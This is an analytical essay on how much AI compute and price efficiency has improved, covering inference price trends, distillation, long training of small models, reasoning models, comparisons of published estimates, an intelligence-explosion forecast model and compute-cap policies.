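In 2025, Epoch AI reported much faster price falls. For each of six benchmarks, it took the scores of well-known models as targets, identified the successively cheaper models that matched or beat each score, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per token. Prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. Using only data from January 2024 on, the median was 200x.

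The fastest price declines come from short periods and few models. The price trend for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond is based on four models released over seven months, whose prices fell by a factor of 62, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives a factor of about 900.

Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they counted the tokens each model used, covered a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per fit. The later period is a weak explanation, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024. Token counts matter most for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. For the models it included, switching from price per token to total cost changed the rate by at most about 2x. The larger number of models and the inclusion of reasoning models probably matter more.

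Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower rate of very roughly 5–10x a year, and acknowledges that the older estimate isn't ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models for the benchmarks. In one example of the newer trend, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6x but the total cost fell only about 3x, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A comparison of token prices alone would have shown the cost rising.

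Epoch AI's fuller analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026), finds a faster fall. It estimates that the cost of a fixed score has dropped about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13x a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This rate reflects changes in algorithms, hardware and profit margins, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3x for algorithms alone.

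Individual examples can be far from the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that an OpenAI o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this fall at 725-fold. At 13x a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

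### Why the bill for the best models rose

The price of a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The best models became larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. If computation becomes 10x cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100x more of it, that score costs 10x more than the previous best did. The estimate of the yearly rise is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

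Part of the apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more on each answer. Among the models with the best score for their price, GPQA results improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. Improvement on the mathematics benchmark was only about 15% slower. They suggest that mathematics gained more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly raising the cost of each answer.

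The average price customers pay per token also depends on which models they choose. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some of the 1.7x fall in price probably came from businesses switching to weaker models rather than paying less for the same performance.

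## Distillation, long training and reasoning: savings paid for at another stage

Part of the fall in serving prices comes from compute that developers spend earlier. A small model can be cheap to run because its developer trained it on a large model's outputs or for much longer than usual. Reasoning models, by contrast, need less training to reach a given score but use more compute to generate their much longer answers.

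| Technique | What gets cheaper | What gets more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training the small model, by up to 33x | Training and running the large model that teaches it |
| Long training of a small model | Each answer, by about 5x | Training, by about 16x |
| Reasoning | Training for a given score, by about 10x | Each answer, by 20x or more |

Multiplying 33, 5 and 10 gives 1,650x, but no developer's total compute falls that far, because the three factors apply to different uses of compute and the product leaves out everything in the last column.

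### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. The student learns more from each example this way than from ordinary training text, which shows only the token that came next.

A well-known early case is DistilBERT (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*), which has half the layers and 60% of the parameters of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5, and ran about 1.6 times as fast.

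Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, a saving of 33x. That figure may actually come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that Facebook trained for much longer than BERT. Sanh and colleagues compare DistilBERT's training run only with RoBERTa's, and DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are 2.9% of RoBERTa's 24,576. The saving over BERT itself was probably much smaller.

The student didn't quite match BERT's performance either. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9. Besides training targets, the teacher also supplied the student's starting weights, which were copied from every other BERT layer. Starting from random weights instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points lost by removing the teacher's probabilities from training.

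Even if the 3% figure is right, it leaves out the teacher's compute. Suppose that a teacher takes 100 units of compute and each student takes 3, while training a model of the same quality from scratch takes 100.

| Students | All from scratch | Teacher plus students | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 0.97x |
| 10 | 1,000 | 130 | 7.7x |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 25x |

Distilling a single student saves no compute, and the saving approaches 33x only with very many students. The saving is larger if the developer also wants to use the teacher. Training two models from scratch takes 200 units of compute, while training a teacher and distilling one student takes 103, a saving of 1.9x.

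The table also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher on the student's training text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) counts three units of compute per token for training a model and one for running it, both in proportion to the model's size. Running a teacher ten times as large as its student therefore adds 10/3 of the student's training compute, which raises the 3 in the example to 13. The saving across ten students is then only 4.3x, or 7.1x if the developer stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them for all ten.

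Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. If a developer wants one student and must also train the teacher, the formula predicts that ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation at every compute budget. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss up to a certain budget, which is higher for larger students. Above that budget, ordinary training does as well. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. These results are for loss on web text, so they may not apply to students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning.

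Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the student's compute. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues credit Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 10x. The fine-tuning added only 2.5% to Orca's training compute, but by the survey's figures, training GPT-4 took about 240 times as much compute as all of Orca's training. Epoch AI also notes that this kind of gain doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model, because the student needs a better model to learn from.

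### Distillation as an explanation for falling prices

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason the algorithmic part of inference costs falls by about 3x a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach scores that used to require a larger model.

A commenter objected that distillation should produce a large gain only once. For instance, after Google started distilling its small Gemini models from its large ones, both presumably improved at the same rate. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters and another distils the later Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models might score the same, though the newer one needs about 2.5x less compute per token.

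According to the reply, one invention could keep lowering prices, but the continuing gains would come from better teachers, so an estimate of the total saving would have to include the compute used to train them. The reply also doesn't show how much of the 3x comes from distillation rather than from mixture of experts or better data.

A direct test would fix the student's size, design and training budget and change only the teacher, using leading models from successive years. Researchers could then measure how much larger a student of the older teacher has to be to match a student of the newer one. Distillation could explain most of the price fall if that ratio were close to 3x a year, but not if it were close to 1x. A comparison group without a teacher would show how much the other methods had improved. Some studies find fast progress even after excluding distilled models, but they measure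 training compute, so they don't settle a question about inference.

### Training small models for longer

A developer can also reduce the compute needed to serve a model without using a teacher, by training a smaller model on more text. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises training compute but leaves out the compute used for serving. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that Meta used far more tokens than the rule suggests, with 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

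The size of the trade follows from the loss formula given earlier. A smaller model has a larger error from its size, so the developer has to train it on more text to reach the same loss. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (0.34 for size and 0.28 for data), a model half the optimal size needs 2.4x as much text and 1.2x as much training compute. A model an eighth of the optimal size needs about 800x as much text and 100x as much training compute. Below about a tenth of the optimal size, the error from the model's size alone exceeds the target, so no amount of text is enough.

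In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that this technique can usefully cut inference compute by up to about 5x, in exchange for 16x more training compute. They also studied a form of pruning that retrains the model after each round of cuts. From the two techniques together, they concluded that developers can generally cut inference compute by about 10x if they increase training compute by 10x to 100x.

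Extra training reduces total compute only if people use the model enough that the compute saved in serving exceeds the compute added in training.

| Training compute | Compute per answer | Pays if serving the original model would take more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1/2 | 0.4 times its training compute |
| 10x | 1/10 | 10 times its training compute |
| 100x | 1/10 | 110 times its training compute |

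Villalobos and Atkinson consider 300 million people who each send one 1,000-token query a day to a model the size of GPT-3. After a year, serving has used about ten times as much compute as training the model with the Chinchilla rule. Over that year, using 10x more training compute to cut the compute per answer by 10x would save about as much as it added. Using 100x more would take over ten years to recover, while halving the model's size would yield a net saving within weeks. Graphcore Research's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a summary of the 2024 paper, puts the threshold for choosing a substantially smaller model at about a billion requests.

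Villalobos and Atkinson expect most combinations to save less than the product of the separate savings. Long training and pruning, for example, both work by reducing the number of parameters, so a developer probably can't get the full saving from each. In the board game Hex, however, the savings multiplied almost fully when they combined a different balance of model size and training data with a search that looks further ahead before each move. They expect combinations to save at most 100x to 1,000x on most tasks, always in exchange for more compute at the other stage.

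Inference compute can also replace training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10x to 100x more inference compute can make up for about 10x less training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* tested this on the science test GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14x as many. The smaller model probably uses less compute per token, so inference compute may rise by less than 14x.

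### Early post-training methods

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey covers many methods that developers apply after pre-training. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a compute-equivalent gain can vary between tasks.

They ran no experiments of their own. Where they could, they looked for a published case in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 20x. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could use a translation tool.

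Other estimates are extrapolations based on the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The estimate for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, is one of these. Majority voting means generating many answers and submitting the most common one.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5x | 6x |
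| MMLU-STEM, science and mathematics exams | 5x | 12x |
| OCWCourses, university problems | 67x | 2,400x |
| MATH, competition problems | 1,700x | 1,200,000x |

By these figures, majority voting multiplies the gain by 1.2 on GSM8K and by about 700 on MATH. Davidson and colleagues call some of the estimates implausibly high. If extra training compute barely improves the baseline's score on a test, a modest improvement in score converts into a very large amount of compute. The estimate then reflects the baseline's poor scaling more than the technique's benefit.

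The 3,900x for InstructGPT mentioned earlier comes from multiplying a 30x gain from fine-tuning on human examples by a 130x gain from reinforcement learning. The models in that comparison differed in size by only about 130x, so no pair of them could confirm the total. In a joint measurement for AlphaCode, a programming model, six techniques together gave a much smaller gain of just over 6x. Three of the six slightly lowered the share of problems solved when the developers added them. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains usually fall far below the product of the individual gains, but they found too few studies that measured both.

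### Reasoning and longer answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer trains it with reinforcement learning to make those steps useful. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, August 2025) estimates that early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about 10x more pre-training compute, with a range of 1x to 100x.

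Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different levels of pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, matching o1 would take about 9x the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. The 9x estimate could be too low, because newer GPT models also had better algorithms. Fitting scores to compute alone credits those gains to compute and so overstates the benefit of more pre-training.

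The gain from reasoning depends heavily on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of Epoch AI's benchmarks, including one on guessing where a photo was taken, showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no such speedup on WeirdML, a coding test that allows few attempts and no external tools, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

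Reasoning also makes each answer longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2–3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its "extended thinking" multiplied the count by another 10–20. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain to reasoning training and half to extended thinking. But they credit training with all of the improvement measured without extended thinking, even though those answers were already 2–3 times as long.

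Toby Ord later reanalyzed the same data and corrected for this by comparing the models at equal output length. He drew a trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it.

| Test | Total gain, in percentage points | At equal length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
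| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock mathematics competition | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The figures in the "longer answers" column also can't be attributed to length alone, because the training taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. Without that training, the older model might have gained much less from writing more.

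The extra tokens can use more compute than the training they replace. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute, and a developer can reach a higher score either by raising that to 1,000 units or by adding reasoning. Under the Chinchilla rule, the larger run produces a model about 3.2 times as large, so each answer takes about 3.2 times as much compute. Reasoning raises training compute only to about 120 units, but if answers are 30 times as long, each takes 30 times as much compute. Reasoning then uses less compute overall only if serving the original model would have taken less than about 33 units, a third of its training compute. The threshold is higher if users turn on extended thinking only for difficult questions.

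## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the twelve estimates in the table, eleven give a total, from about 1.1x to 22,000x, and one gives only a yearly rate. The two largest totals come from compounding a yearly rate and from extending curves fitted to small models, not from running an old and a new method side by side.

| Case | Cost counted | Target | Baseline | Method | Total | Per year |
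|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Training FLOPs | 79.1% on ImageNet | AlexNet, 2012 | Joint measurement | 44x | 1.7x |
| Published language models | Training FLOPs | Fixed loss | Models of 2014 | Observational estimate | 22,000x | 3.0x |
| Transformer components | Training FLOPs | Loss of 5.3 | 2017-style Transformer | Joint measurement | 1.33x or 2.7x | 1.05x or 1.2x |
| LSTM to Transformer | Training FLOPs | Loss of a 10²²-FLOP run | LSTM | Extrapolation | 3,360x | 2.1x |
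| Data and recipes | Training FLOPs | Average of ten tests | 2019 data and recipe | Joint measurement | 15x | 1.57x |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time on fixed chips | Loss of 3.28 | llm.c, 2024 | Joint measurement | 31x | 6.6x |
| GPT-2-class model | Dollars | GPT-2's average on 22 tests | GPT-2, 2019 | New run against an estimated old cost | 600x | 2.5x |
| Muon | Training text | Muon's final loss | Tuned AdamW | Paired runs | 1.1x–1.4x | no time span |
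| 8-bit weights with speculative decoding | Time per token | Nearly the same output | 16-bit model | Joint measurement | 1.28x | no time span |
| Google's Gemini assistant | Energy per median prompt | None held fixed | May 2024 | Metering | 33x | 33x |
| Open-model prices | Dollars, without hardware gains | Fixed science-test score | Earlier open models | Observational estimate | rate only | 3.2x |
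| Long training of a small model | FLOPs per answer | Same loss | Chinchilla-style model | Calculation | 5x, for 16x more training | no time span |

Six of the nine yearly rates lie between 1.5x and 3.3x, but differences within that range compound. Over ten years, 1.57x a year becomes about 90x, while 3.2x a year becomes about 110,000x. The rates also measure different things. For example, the 2.5x rate for a GPT-2-class model includes the effect of cheaper chips, unlike the 1.7x rate for image classifiers.

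### Products and joint measurements

Eight comparisons have both a product estimate and a joint measurement. The last column is the logarithm of the joint saving divided by the logarithm of the product, so 100% means the savings multiply fully.

| Techniques combined | Product | Joint saving | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer components, fitted lines | 3.55x | 1.33x | 23% |
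| Transformer components, training curves | 3.55x | 2.7x | 78% |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, fitted lines | 21.7x | 7.9x | 67% |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, training curves | 7.8x | 5.9x | 86% |
| Three techniques, 50M-parameter GPT-2 | 3.65x | 3.48x | 96% |
| The same three, 110M parameters | 1.92x | 1.80x | 90% |
| Newer data and newer recipe | 44x | 15x | 71% |
| Pruning and quantizing AlexNet (file size) | 53x | 27x | 83% |

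The joint saving is smaller than the product in every row, but it would be a mistake to discount every published product by a typical share. The first four rows all come from one set of experiments on very small models, and the share for the Transformer components is either 23% or 78%, depending on how Gundlach and colleagues read off the joint saving.

The share also depends on which techniques a researcher groups together. In both rows based on fitted lines, the product is about 2.7x too high, but the shares are 23% and 67% because the second comparison includes the large step from the LSTM. Adding a hypothetical technique that saved 1,000x and multiplied fully with the four components would raise the share from 23% to 88%, even though the four components would interact as before.

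Overlap biases the product in opposite directions depending on whether an experiment adds techniques or removes them, so a discount derived from one kind of experiment could worsen an estimate based on the other.

Applying a discount to the 22,000x figure makes no sense, because Ho and colleagues didn't get it by multiplying the savings from separate techniques. Applying the shares in the table anyway would give results from about 9x to 15,000x.

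### The largest sources of disagreement

The next table ranks five reasons why totals differ, with each gap given in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It separates gaps between actual runs from gaps that depend on a calculation or an extrapolation.

| Source | Gap between actual runs | Orders | Calculated or extrapolated gap | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The $73 GPT-2-class run: 9.2x over a 2024 run, 600x over 2019 | 1.8 | Mixture of experts: 2x over a dense Transformer, 3,360x over an LSTM | 3.2 |
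| Scale of the run | LSTM to Transformer: 7.9x at a loss of 5.3, 29x at 4.4 | 0.6 | The same switch: 7.9x at about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 3,600x at 10²² | 2.7 |
| Task | Selected web text: 1.8x on pronouns, 10.4x on school science | 0.8 | Minerva's fine-tuning: 5x on school mathematics, 1,700x on competition problems | 2.5 |
| What counts as cost | ResNet-50's accuracy: 10x in FLOPs, 184x in dollars | 1.3 | One distilled student: 33x without the teacher's compute, 0.97x with it | 1.5 |
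| Interaction | Data and recipes: 15x jointly, 44x as a product | 0.5 | no larger case | 0.5 |

In both columns, the baseline matters most and interaction between techniques (whether their savings multiply) matters least of the five. But researchers combined only a few techniques in these cases, and a forecast that multiplied twenty separate factors could be off by much more.

Baseline and scale aren't independent. The LSTM is a weak baseline mainly because the comparison is at a large scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress of only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the 2023 budget on their trend for notable models, their total is about a hundred times the Moore's law figure. The effect of scale is the least certain entry, because most of it is extrapolated.

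The table leaves out statistical error, which for the 22,000x estimate is larger than any of these gaps. The interval for the annual rate behind it is 1.5x to 64x, which compounds over nine years to anything from under 40x to more than 10¹⁶x.

Better reporting would remove most of the disagreement about how many resources each method uses. Researchers can say whether they count FLOPs, time, energy or money, and whether they include the teacher model and the search for good settings. They can also tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and say which method's budget they hold fixed. The estimated saving from replacing the LSTM with the modern Transformer is either 365x or 3,600x, depending only on which budget is fixed.

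An estimate also needs to state the period it covers, because the period changes the implied rate of progress. Forethought assigns a 155x gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 2017–2025, which implies that the compute needed halves every 13 months. Gundlach, who led the paper the figure comes from, assigns the gain to 2012–2023, which implies a halving time of about 18 months.

Compute savings differ by scale, by task, and by whether the starting point is an LSTM or a Transformer. Reporting a curve for each task would show these differences but wouldn't remove them. The techniques also interact, but measuring the interaction takes only a run that combines them.

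Several causes can contribute to the gap between the 1.57x a year for data and recipes and the 3x a year from published models. Over six years, these rates compound to 15x and about 730x. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attribute the gap partly to their small runs, short inputs, shared tokenizer and fairly easy tests, but their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

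### A forecast built from four estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much a conclusion can depend on such choices. The paper models a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. This requires improving both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

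The condition for efficiency is:

g / g_R > 1

Here g is the yearly growth in efficiency and g_R is the yearly growth in research staff, both as natural logarithms. The paper sets g_R at 0.86 and uses a weighted average of four estimates for g.

| Estimate | Factor per year | g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed science-test score, open models | 3.22x | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute, language models | 2.7x | 0.99 | 1/6 |
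| Training compute, image classifiers | 2.5x | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent changes to language models | 1.09x | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5x | 0.92 | |

Prices get half the weight because the model requires the cost of running AI researchers, not the cost of training them. The other three estimates are included because the price data cover few AI models and a short period.

The ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of all the paper's inputs. That share is 0% among the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. According to the paper, the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion.

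Whether the central estimate falls above or below the threshold depends on the weights. Equal weights would lower g to 0.79 and the ratio to 0.92. Dropping the scale-independent estimate and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the ratio to 1.24. Under the paper's assumptions about uncertainty, the efficiency condition would hold in roughly 42% of draws with equal weights and 68% without the scale-independent estimate, compared with the published 56%.

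The scale-independent estimate is the most questionable of the four. It takes the total from Gundlach and colleagues and removes every gain that grows with compute. (The forecast uses an older version of that total, 6,930x, but the remainder is still about 2.6x in the latest version.) But a developer with a fixed budget also gains from switching to Transformers, so 1.09x a year understates past progress at fixed compute. Using Gundlach's figure for 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 1.58x a year, would raise the ratio to 1.14. Whether that figure is a better guide to the future depends on whether researchers will find another change as important as the Transformer.

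The pooling also understates the uncertainty. The paper sets the spread of g by averaging the error ranges of the four estimates, which ignores how much the estimates differ. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02. One of the four estimates, 0.09, has a sixth of the weight, but it lies almost six standard deviations below the middle of that range on a log scale, so the simulation practically never draws a value that low.

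The ratio also depends on its denominator, g_R, which rises to 1.15 if the compute used for experiments counts as a research input. The ratio then falls to 0.80. Anson Ho's guess of 10x a year for training would instead raise it to 2.7. But Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that an explosion now seems less likely than before, because much of the measured progress may have required larger training runs.

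### Scale dependence and limits on compute

One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs and also restrict AI research, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer under the cap could match an uncapped 10²⁶-FLOP run in about four years.

If progress is slower at fixed compute, as Forethought argues, restrictions on research would be less necessary. Catching up would take about seven years with a halving time of 13 months, and about ten years with a halving time of 18 months. Both halving times include the gain from the switch to Transformers, which has already happened, so catching up would take longer without another gain of that size.

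The same reasoning counts against a different policy, *AI 2040*, which would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035 while slowing research into better algorithms. If savings grow with scale, new techniques become easier to notice as runs grow. In Forethought's example, researchers would still notice a badly built Transformer that saved only 100x over an LSTM instead of 1,000x.

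Scale dependence could make progress by AI systems doing research with a fixed amount of compute slower or faster than the usual estimates suggest. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than those estimates suggest, so future progress may be slower too. But larger runs may also make new techniques worthwhile, so AI systems that start with enough compute for 10³²-FLOP runs might find many improvements that don't work at 10²⁷ FLOP. We can infer little from past rates about how many such techniques exist, so this possibility is more a reason for uncertainty than evidence of faster progress.

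Progress from better data may depend less on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher cited by Patel and Han, suggests that automated researchers could find such improvements by training models on different text and comparing the results. The fixed stock of web text would still limit the gains from better selection. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to work better in larger models, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward success, but it knows of no clean measurement of this effect. METR (2026) says that pre-training is only one part of AI research, and that it is an open question how a speedup there would combine with the rest.

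### Finding new techniques under a cap

A cap could also slow progress by preventing researchers from discovering techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, it estimated the total FLOPs of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a limit of eight H100 chips.

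The two kinds of cap block different work. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed almost no FLOPs to develop but used far more hardware than eight H100s. The Transformer would have stayed within both caps, since its experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on eight older chips. Researchers therefore don't always need a large run to discover a technique whose savings grow with scale, although they may need one to learn how valuable it is.

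The "half" counts every innovation equally, so it doesn't mean half the compute savings would have survived. If a few changes produced most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the surviving share depends on whether those changes fall under the cap. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real research used more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully.

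Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed a significant number of FLOPs, the requirement grew about 2.5x a year. If the trends continue, the median requirement by 2028 would be about 10²⁴ FLOPs and hardware equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels could then slow research.
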